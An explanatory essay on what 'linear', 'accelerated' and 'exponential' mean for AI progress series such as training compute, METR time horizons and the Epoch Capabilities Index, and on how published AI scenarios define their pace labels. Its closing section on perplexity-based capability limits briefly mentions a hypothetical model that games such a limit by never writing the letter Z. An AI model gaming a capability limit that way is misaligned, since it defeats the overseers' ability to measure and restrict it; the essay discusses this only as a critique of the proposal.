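# Defining "linear", "accelerated" and "exponential" AI progress with measured trends

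## What rate-of-change labels mean and what the AI series measure

People often describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as linear, exponential, accelerated or slowed. "Linear" and "exponential" have exact meanings when applied to a series of dated measurements, so anyone can check whether the series fits them. The answer depends on what is measured. In *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reports both kinds of growth. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one number per model, has been rising by 14 points a year, and Epoch AI describes that rise as linear. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, has grown exponentially for the leading language models, by a factor of five a year since 2020.

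These are largely the same models, from the same companies. Both statements are correct, because points on an invented scale can rise steadily while a count of physical operations multiplies steadily. But a reader who saw only one statement would get a very different idea of the pace from a reader who saw only the other.

### Five shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount each year, and exponentially if it gains the same proportion. One equation covers both and a good deal in between. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, used it to study the early weeks of epidemics:

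y′ = r · y^p

Here y is the quantity, y′ its rate of increase, r sets the pace and the exponent p sets the shape. With p = 0 the current size drops out, so the increase is the same every year. That is linear growth, y = y₀ + rt, where y₀ is the starting value and t the time in years. With p = 1 the increase is proportional to the current size, which gives exponential growth, y = y₀ · e^(rt). For p between 0 and 1 growth is subexponential: the quantity adds more each year, but less than in proportion to its size, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. The formula is then

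y = (y₀^(1−p) + r(1−p)t)^(1/(1−p))

By the doubling-time test linear growth is subexponential too, as the extreme case.

Chowell and Viboud stop at p = 1. Above 1, the same formula gives superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The formula's curve then reaches infinity at a finite date, so *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves*, another paper on epidemics, rules out values above 1. A real quantity can still follow the curve for a limited time. Superexponential growth can also stay finite at every date, as it does when the logarithm of a quantity grows exponentially.

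Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* gives the general form, y′ = r · y^p · (1 − y/K), and p = 1 turns it into the ordinary logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

Far below the ceiling the curve is practically exponential. Near the ceiling growth dies away.

The numbers in this table are invented. Every row starts at 1 with r = 0.5, and the logistic row has a ceiling of 10.

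| Growth | Formula | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | 1 + 0.5t | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Subexponential (p = 0.5) | (1 + 0.25t)² | 1.00 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Logistic (p = 1, K = 10) | 10 / (1 + 9e^(−0.5t)) | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 4.51 | 5.75 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | e^(0.5t) | 1.00 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 | 12.18 |
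| Superexponential (p = 1.25) | 1 / (1 − 0.125t)⁴ | 1.00 | 1.71 | 3.16 | 6.55 | 16.00 | 50.57 |

The rows range from 1.50 to 1.71 after one year and from 3.5 to more than 50 after five. The superexponential row reaches infinity in year 8. The subexponential and logistic rows stay within 14% of each other for all five years, so they would be hard to tell apart in real data, even though the logistic row eventually levels off at 10 and the subexponential row keeps rising forever.

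Even a small error in the assumed shape of growth can make forecasts inaccurate. Chowell and Viboud simulated 500 outbreaks with p = 0.96, which is very nearly exponential, and fitted a plain exponential to the first 15 days of each. Within the next 15 days, the forecasts diverged widely from the simulated cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faces a similar problem in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its ongoing measurements of how long a task AI models can handle. METR chooses not to fit a logistic curve to these data. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

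### Multiples, orders of magnitude and doubling times

People quote an exponential growth rate as a yearly multiple, as orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or as a doubling time, and Epoch AI's trends page uses all three. The yearly multiple, m, is the factor by which the quantity grows in a year. An OOM is a factor of ten, so the number of OOMs a year is log₁₀ m. The doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ m, or about 3.61 divided by the OOMs a year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so m = 5, log₁₀ m = 0.70, and the doubling time is 5.2 months.

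| Increase per year | Yearly multiple | OOMs a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02× | 0.009 | 35 years |
| 49% | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 2× | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 150% | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9.1 months |
| 400% | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| 900% | 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

(Five times a year is an increase of 400%, not 500%. People slip on this constantly.)

Multiples are the worst of the three for comparing rates. When growth slows from 5× to 2.5× a year, the rate falls by 43%, from 0.70 to 0.40 OOMs a year, rather than by half. Dividing one rate by another makes sense in OOMs because no growth is zero OOMs, whereas as a multiple it is 1×. OOMs also make arithmetic easy. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, which is four OOMs and takes 5.7 years at 0.7 OOMs a year.

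### Three common confusions

Exponential growth can be slow. A savings account that pays 2% a year grows exponentially, but if it starts at 100, a quantity that also starts at 100 and gains 50 a year stays ahead of it for about 240 years. Cook (2008), in *Exponential growth doesn’t mean what you think it means*, calls some exponential growth "excruciatingly slow". In ordinary English, "exponential" can also describe any extremely rapid increase, and Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?* defends including that sense because lexicographers record how people use words. One scenario in the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) is based on "exponential AI advancement", a phrase that by itself could have either meaning. Data can test whether progress follows an exponential curve, but testing whether it is extremely rapid also requires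 a definition of how fast that is.

"Accelerated" may mean that the amount added each year is rising, or that the growth rate is rising. Exponential growth always accelerates in the first sense, even at a 2% growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. On that trend, sales are accelerating in the first sense because the yearly gain keeps getting bigger, but slowing in the second because the growth rate has roughly halved, from 0.78 to 0.40 OOMs a year. Below, "accelerated" on its own means growing at a faster rate than in a stated earlier period, called the baseline period.

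For an index such as ECI, which has no natural zero, the rate of change is measured in points per year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024, but these percentages are not directly comparable. The ECI figure means 90% more points per year. The time-horizon figure, if it refers to the slope of the logarithm as in Epoch AI's later work, means that a horizon doubling every seven months would start to double every five. Progress can also be both linear and accelerated. ECI's rise of 14 points per year is linear, but much faster than the 6 points per year that Epoch AI finds for models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's o1 models introduced in September 2024.

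Charts cause the remaining confusion. Equal distances represent equal amounts on an ordinary axis but equal multiples on a logarithmic one. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* explains that the slope on a logarithmic axis therefore shows relative change. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a chart, which readers can mistake for linear progress.

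Readers do misread logarithmic axes. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of American COVID-19 deaths, half of them with a linear axis and half with a logarithmic one, and asked in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had risen more. Their regression results imply that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. However, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that a logarithmic axis helped people see where an exponential curve was heading, at least for growth rates of around 31%. Much of the difference is probably because extending a straight line is easy, while reading amounts off a logarithmic axis is hard. That doesn't explain all of it, since the logarithmic group in Romano and colleagues' experiment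 also made worse forecasts, mostly too high, perhaps because US deaths were by then growing more slowly than exponentially.

Statistical reports can mislead in the same way even without a chart. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons and then fits eight candidate curves, including a "linear" and an "exponential" one. Because the curves are fitted to the logarithm, "linear" means that the time horizon, measured in hours, grows exponentially, and "exponential" means that it grows double-exponentially.

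### What the series measure

Epoch AI publishes most of the data relevant to these labels. The public database it describes in *AI scaling* covers more than 3,700 machine-learning models from 1950 to the present, with data on training compute, dataset size and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Many of the figures are estimates because developers often don't disclose the real ones. The growth rate also depends on which models the series includes. Epoch AI gives 4.4× a year for AI models since 2010 and 5× a year for leading language models since 2020. A series that includes only the leading models at each date is called a frontier series.

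Dataset size is the amount of material a model learns from. For language models, it is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI tracks both dataset size and compute, and also studies how much data remains available for training.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It is not measured directly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the trend in capability with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. It concludes that the same capability needs around six times less compute each year. Any error in the capability scale or the compute figures carries over into this estimate, so the capability, compute and efficiency series are not independent evidence. Effective compute is training compute multiplied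 by the gain in efficiency. If training compute grew 5× a year and efficiency 6×, effective compute would grow 30× a year, or 0.70 + 0.78 = 1.48 OOMs.

Capability is the hardest to quantify, and two measures dominate. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR uses over a hundred tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has skilled professionals attempt most of them. It runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of success probability against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs, and it doesn't guarantee how the AI will do on any single task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded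 at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

ECI uses item response theory, which, as Epoch AI notes, educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. ECI's method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark (a standard test for AI) on one scale. Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it advises readers to compare differences between scores and ignore the absolute values.

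That largely explains how ECI can be linear while many other measures are exponential. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship still held, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or about sevenfold annual growth in the time horizon, so the same progress would be linear in points and exponential in hours.

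### Why scenarios put pace into words

Scenarios mostly don't use such units. A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could go, and planners use several at once to see whether a policy would work in all of them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, grouped by whether AI progress will have slowed, continued or taken off. The report says they are not predictions and gives no likelihoods. It describes outcomes, such as the kinds of thinking at which people still beat AI, rather than advances in particular models, which could soon be out of date.

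That choice seems reasonable for a department planning its workforce, which needs to picture a labour market more than a rate of AI progress. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, arrange their own five scenarios on a chart with the speed of AI progress as one axis, and concede that the axes are "not precisely defined". A rough ordering is enough to distinguish the five scenarios, but not to tell a year or two later which of them the data resemble.

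## How published AI scenarios have defined their labels

Published scenarios differ widely in how precisely they define their labels. The definitions in the five exercises below range from a single adjective to a formula that anyone can recalculate.

The loosest definitions are in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), the full version of the Forum's jobs scenarios mentioned above. It combines two levels of worker readiness with two kinds of AI progress, "exponential" and "incremental", and gives neither kind a number. It also uses "gradual" and "steady" interchangeably with "incremental". A table measures AI capability by the average score of the five best models on MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions that combine text and images. The baseline is 84.2, and arrows show which way the score moves in each scenario. But MMMU scores stop at 100, so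 the average can rise by at most 19%, and both the exponential and the incremental futures would soon end up near that ceiling.

### Labels defined by outcomes

The UK Government Office for Science defines its labels by what AI can do in 2030. If progress has slowed, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it has continued, AI matches most people at most of these tasks, and if it has taken off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. An annex adds rough task lengths. In the slowed future, AI completes tasks that would take an experienced person days, at least in fields such as software where a computer can check the answer. In the continued future, the tasks could take that person a month or longer, and if progress has taken off, AI can pursue goals over any length of time. Even the slowed future includes considerable progress, since the lowest score on the Office's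 capability scale of 1 to 5 means AI substantially more capable than in 2026.

An outcome only counts as a slowdown relative to some trend, and the Office's figures imply two different ones. The Office reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, but it also cites METR's figures of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. At one doubling every seven months, 4 minutes would have grown to only 39 minutes by then. Reaching 12 hours takes a doubling about every three months. If task length now started to double every five months, that would be an acceleration relative to the seven-month trend and a slowdown relative to the three-month one.

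Another difficulty is that progress slows only after 2028 in both of the Office's slow scenarios, so a chart drawn in 2027 could look the same under all three labels. The Office tells policymakers to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they are heading for, but it does not answer that question.

### Labels as settings in a grid

Two other groups use morphological analysis, in which researchers list the variables that matter, give each one a few possible values, and discard the combinations that make no sense. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 variables, which give 15,116,544 combinations. One variable is speed, with values such as "moderate takeoff" and "fast takeoff", and experts rated how likely and how serious each value would be. This method is good for studying which speeds go with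 which kinds of competition or control, and it doesn't require a growth rate because the experts rate descriptions.

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the *Advanced AI* scenarios, started with 25 variables and kept nine. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations, and reduced these to a handful of stories. Some of the questions have numeric thresholds. For example, "Automated AI R&D" means that AI could speed up AI research and development as a whole at least threefold. The Centre added the pace of AI progress, which isn't one of the nine variables, when it put numbers on the finished stories.

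Compute for the year's largest training run initially grows 2.5× a year in the scenario called Plateau and 3.5× in the one called Take-off. The growth rate then declines in every scenario, apart from a few events written into the plot. The starting rates equal 0.40 and 0.54 OOMs a year, below Epoch AI's 0.70 for leading language models, though the two series differ because the Centre tracks only the single largest run. By compute alone, all of the Centre's scenarios would still count as slowdowns, including Take-off. The Centre warns that compute and capability need not move together.

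The Centre measures capability with RE-Bench, METR's test of how well AI does machine-learning research. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the AI, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. Scores in "gradual" scenarios rise by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 points a year and in faster ones by 0.2 to 0.25, with exceptions for dramatic events. Both labels therefore describe roughly linear growth at different speeds, and a measured gain of 0.15 would fit neither. The Centre puts the maximum score a little below 1.7. Starting from 0.75 in 2024, a series that gained 0.25 a year would reach that maximum in under four years, after which the score would stop rising even if AI kept improving rapidly. The Centre calls all these figures illustrative, and they seem most useful for comparing its scenarios with one another.

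### One word, two meanings

None of the scenarios from the UK, the World Economic Forum or the OECD (the economic organisation of mostly rich countries) use the set "linear, accelerated, exponential". The Forum and the OECD also classify exponential growth differently. The Forum uses "exponential" for its fast scenario, while the OECD treats exponential growth as the middle case, in which the current doubling time holds, and uses "accelerates" for faster progress. If task length keeps doubling every seven months, the Forum would presumably call that exponential advancement, and the OECD would class it as continued progress.

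Neither scheme includes "linear". The closest label is the Forum's "incremental", which could equally describe slow exponential growth. A writer who wants to use "linear", "accelerated" and "exponential" will have to define them.

### The OECD's four rules

The OECD scenarios come closest to a definition that data can test. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios called Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. It defines them partly by outcomes, using the OECD's five-level scales for nine abilities, on which level 5 is roughly human level. AI was at level 2 for problem solving in late 2024, and by 2030 it is at level 2, 3, 4 or 5, depending on the scenario.

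Each future also has a historical parallel. Slowing progress resembles the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots, and the discovery of new antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s. Continuing progress resembles Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip. Accelerating progress resembles the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell superexponentially.

An annex then turns the labels into rules for METR's time horizon:

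- Stalls: the horizon doubles once more and stays there.
- Slows: each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- Continues: the doubling time stays the same.
- Accelerates: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

For software tasks the starting horizon is 137 minutes and the starting doubling time is seven months. (The text of the annex gives GPT-5 a horizon of 217 minutes, while its table has 137. METR's figure is 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so 217 looks like "2:17" without the colon. Starting from 217 would have put every path almost five months ahead.)

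Progress Continues is the easiest scenario to check. Its published horizon for mid-2030 is 24 days. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives 35,072 minutes, or 24.4 days. Eight doublings at seven months each take 56 months, so the calculation must start around the end of October 2025, which fits the information cut-off.

The annex uses 24-hour days, counting a month as 43,830 minutes with nights and weekends included, but a time horizon measures hours of human work. The 35,072 minutes are 585 hours, which would take someone working 40 hours a week more than three months. The scenario is therefore much more ambitious than "24 days" sounds.

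The other two growing paths need a formula. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes k times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

d + dk + dk² + … + dkⁿ⁻¹ = d(kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1) months

With d = 7, Progress Slows (k = 1.3) produces 4.7 doublings in 56 months and Progress Accelerates (k = 0.9) produces 15.3. The table shows the resulting horizons in hours of human work. Its last column gives the average rate ratio, which is the growth rate over the period divided by the baseline rate of one doubling every seven months, with both rates expressed as logarithms.

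| Scenario | October 2026 | October 2027 | June 2030 | Doublings by June 2030 | Average rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Slows | 6.8 | 14.8 | 58 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Continues | 7.5 | 24.6 | 585 | 8 | 1 |
| Accelerates | 7.9 | 36 | about 90,000 | 15.3 | 1.9 |

The annex doesn't specify whether the 30% increase in doubling time under Slows and the 10% decrease under Accelerates already apply to the first doubling. If they do, Slows reaches only 4.0 doublings, for a rate ratio of 0.5, and Accelerates reaches 20.9, for a ratio of 2.6.

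After one year, the three growing paths are only about an hour apart, too close for any realistic measurement of a time horizon to distinguish, despite their very different labels. By the end, the rates are further apart than their averages. In mid-2030, the next doubling would take two years under Slows and six weeks under Accelerates, so the rate ratios are then 0.3 and 5.

### Why the accelerating path reaches infinity

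Under Progress Accelerates the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67, and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, because the sum converges:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months

So the horizon becomes infinite about 70 months after the start, in the late summer of 2031. One month earlier, it would be more than 300 million years. This is the superexponential case of the growth equation in the previous section. The OECD's rules correspond to exponents of p = 1 − log₂ k, which gives 0.62 for Slows, 1 for Continues and 1.15 for Accelerates. Three of the four labels therefore have exact mathematical shapes, with Slows subexponential, Continues exponential and Accelerates superexponential.

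The published scenario shows none of this, because it gives the software horizon as ">1 month". Hobbs and colleagues stop all their extrapolations at one month because they assume that the time horizon is not a useful measure beyond that point. That seems right, since it is hard to say what a 90,000-hour task would be. But it also means that the rule behind the label works as a description for only a few years. On the accelerating path, the horizon passes the one-month limit in the first half of 2029.

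The authors call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show how changing it moves the date of the Accelerates scenario. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster. With no acceleration, it could still arrive by 2037. The authors don't state which horizon marks its arrival, but about 20 doublings from late 2025 would fit all three dates.

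The last variant poses the biggest problem for the label "Progress Accelerates", because a world could reach everything described under it without any acceleration, given seven more years. Although the name refers to the speed of progress, most of the scenario's text describes the state the world reaches.

### How the paths compare with later measurements

Progress Stalls was the first scenario whose numerical definition failed. Its ceiling is twice 137 minutes, or 4 hours 34 minutes, but the Government Office for Science gives METR's figure as 12 hours as of February 2026, the month the paper came out. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

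The measurement was also far above the other three paths. By the end of February 2026, the Accelerates path reached about 3 hours 20 minutes, or just over 4 hours if the path starts at GPT-5's release in August 2025, which is more generous. On the OECD's own timing, that path reaches 12 hours a year later, in February 2027. A single measurement of such long tasks is imprecise, but this one would have to be nearly three times too high for the true value to match the fastest of the four paths.

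The experts whom the authors consulted mostly expected performance in 2030 to match Slows or Continues. Slows ends in mid-2030 at a horizon of 58 hours. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science was already reporting early signs that horizons could rise to tasks lasting weeks, and two 40-hour weeks would be 80 hours, well past that endpoint.

The seven-month starting doubling time is more likely to be the problem than the 10% acceleration per doubling. Epoch AI dates a 40% speed-up to October 2024, a year before the OECD's cut-off. That speed-up would already have cut the doubling time to about five months. Over the first year, starting from five months instead of seven adds 0.69 doublings, while making each doubling 10% faster adds 0.07.

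The OECD's accelerating path overtakes a steady five-month doubling time in early 2029, because the effect of the 10% acceleration compounds. For the first three years, when people would be checking the scenarios against data, the baseline doubling time therefore matters more than the acceleration. A steady doubling time of 3.7 months would also produce the accelerating path's 15.3 doublings by mid-2030.

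Together, the two assumptions also give no value for 2030, the year in which the scenario is set. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, at the end of 2029.

Even a five-month doubling time looks too slow for the 12-hour figure, because that trend reaches 12 hours only around October 2026. Going from 137 minutes in August 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026 requires a doubling every two and a half months. A growth rate based on two points is unreliable, because the estimate would change a lot if either model was unusually good or bad for its date. But the two points are enough to show that the leading models had probably already outpaced the trend when it was labelled "continues".

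### Outcomes or rates?

The OECD's experience might seem to favour defining the labels by outcomes. The UK scenarios contain no doubling time that could be wrong and, unlike METR's figures, can cover all kinds of work. The Government Office for Science warns that METR's figures don't imply the same autonomy outside software. In the OECD annex, doubling times range from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for self-driving, so a health department that planned around the software figure alone could be badly misled.

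Labels defined by outcomes also remain usable when a metric can no longer be measured. For example, "AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" still means something when the time horizon has passed a month and nobody has tasks long enough to test it.

But scenarios defined by outcomes are hard to check as they unfold. In the UK's slowed future, AI completes software tasks that would take a person days. The February 2026 figure of 12 hours, measured at a 50% success rate, is already a day and a half of work. AI may therefore have nearly reached the slowed future four months before the report came out, or the description may require a success rate far above 50%. The wording allows both readings, and people could still disagree in 2030 about what "most cognitive tasks" means.

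A stated rate is useful because new data can quickly show that it is wrong. One new measurement ruled out the OECD's stalling path and showed that the seven-month baseline needed to be reconsidered. This was possible only because Hobbs and colleagues published the starting value, the doubling time and the rule for changing it. They also present the extrapolations as one input among many, so the failure of the software numbers doesn't affect most of their scenarios' content.

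The two kinds of label can also contradict each other, so a scenario that uses both under one name needs a rule for which one decides. For example, suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 with a doubling time of three months, and each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, which is the OECD's rule for Progress Slows. By mid-2030, a doubling would take a year and a half and the horizon would be about 1,500 hours. Growth would have slowed throughout, but AI would be handling tasks two and a half times as long as the OECD expects if progress continues.

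## Choosing a scale and writing thresholds for each label

New data can contradict a stated rate of progress only if the numbers used to measure it have a fixed meaning. If researchers could stretch the scale unevenly and still call it a fair measure of the same thing, they could turn a linear series into an exponential one. They therefore need to choose a scale before setting thresholds.

### What each label needs from a scale

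The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by how much one can change the numbers without changing what they mean. A ratio scale has a true zero, where there is none of the quantity, so only the unit is arbitrary. Training compute can be counted in operations or in trillions of operations, and a fivefold increase is fivefold either way. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, and on an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers has meaning.

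| Scale | Harmless changes (a is positive) | Examples | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | y → ay | Operations, dollars, minutes | Every shape of growth |
| Interval | y → ay + b | Degrees Celsius, ECI if its model holds | Linear growth, and changes in points per year |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | A ranking of models | Rising, level or falling |

ECI shows why "exponential" needs a scale with a true zero. Epoch AI fixed GPT-5 at 150, so a year's gain of 14 points from there is a 9% increase. If Epoch AI had fixed GPT-5 at 50 and kept the points the same size, the same gain would be a 28% increase. A percentage growth rate for ECI therefore depends mostly on Epoch AI's arbitrary choice of zero, which doesn't affect a rate in points per year.

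A scale needs more than a true zero. Benchmark percentages have a true zero, but 0% only means that a model got every question in that particular set wrong. The same model might score 40% on an easier set. An operation or a minute, by contrast, is the same size whichever models are being compared.

### One series, three shapes

Suppose a model gets one question right for every 16 it gets wrong, and this ratio, the odds of a correct answer, quadruples every year. The first row of the table gives the odds, the second gives the percentage of correct answers, and the third gives an index equal to 100 + 10 × log₄(odds), which is 100 at even odds and rises 10 points with each quadrupling.

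| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Percentage correct | 5.9 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 94.1 | 98.5 |
| Index | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |

All three rows describe the same answers to the same questions, but the odds grow exponentially, the index grows linearly, and the percentage speeds up, then slows down and flattens out. Someone who followed only the percentage would see yearly gains fall from 30 percentage points to 4 and might conclude that AI progress had stalled.

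Something similar happened with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The gain fell from 2.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Random guessing would get 25%, and because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, no model can score much above 93% without cheating. If we divide each score's distance above 25% by its distance below 93%, (s − 25)/(93 − s), the result rises 1.6-fold both times, which looks like steady exponential growth. If slightly more questions were faulty and the ceiling were 92%, the increases would be 1.8-fold and 1.9-fold, and progress would seem to be speeding up.

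ECI gets around the ceiling by assuming that one extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale, much like the index in the table. The steps are equal only in this sense. Someone who stretched the scale unevenly and adjusted the assumed curve to match could fit the same scores equally well. The assumption is standard and sensible, but the finding that ECI rises linearly depends on it.

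Different measures can also show different trends over the same period. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, picks out the three measures its author distrusts least. It finds linear improvement on ECI and exponential improvement on HCAST, a set of software tasks from METR. On ADeLe, which rates questions by the abilities they require, growth was at least exponential until the o1 models appeared, then slowed to what might be linear.

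### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public over a scale of this kind. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies track how well their models predict text, measured by perplexity, and agree on limits they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted this measure in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their description of perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" and notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer,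 replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The measure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, its loss over N tokens is

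L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the loss on its own internal code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The later figures are 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI hasn't released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

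A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, but no model can reach it because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses. The drop from 0.761 to 0.732 removes 4% of the removable loss if the floor is 0, but 26% if the floor is 0.65. Pachocki expects progress to appear to slow near the floor, while ever smaller drops in loss bring larger leaps in intelligence. If so, equal drops in loss don't represent equal gains in intelligence, and a straight line on this chart would not mean steady progress.

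Loss is also hard to compare between companies because it is averaged per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a text equally well but one uses tokens that are 10% longer, its loss is 10% higher, say 0.99 instead of 0.90. That difference of 0.09 is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of token set between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokens, and scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies may need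 to report bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

Kaplan's main objection to loss is that it doesn't reflect the improvement from reinforcement learning, which companies use after pretraining to reward models for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, as 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scores only 137, so ranking models by loss sometimes puts them in the wrong order of capability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

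In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress therefore didn't show up in perplexity, though the result may not carry over to the leading closed models. Loss can also improve faster than ECI. METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in ECI. Judged by loss alone, AI progress would have looked nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, when reasoning models arrived, and explosive afterwards.

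A scale can be less informative for enforcing a limit than for labelling a trend, because an auditor needs to know only whether a model is above or below the limit. Perplexity might therefore work for limits even though it cannot show whether progress is linear or exponential. Kaplan still objects that companies could make their loss look worse and lose almost nothing by it, because no customer pays for a low loss, and that a cap would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that games the limit by never writing the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and have infinite perplexity. They still think the limits would do more good than harm, with competent auditors and alongside other measures.

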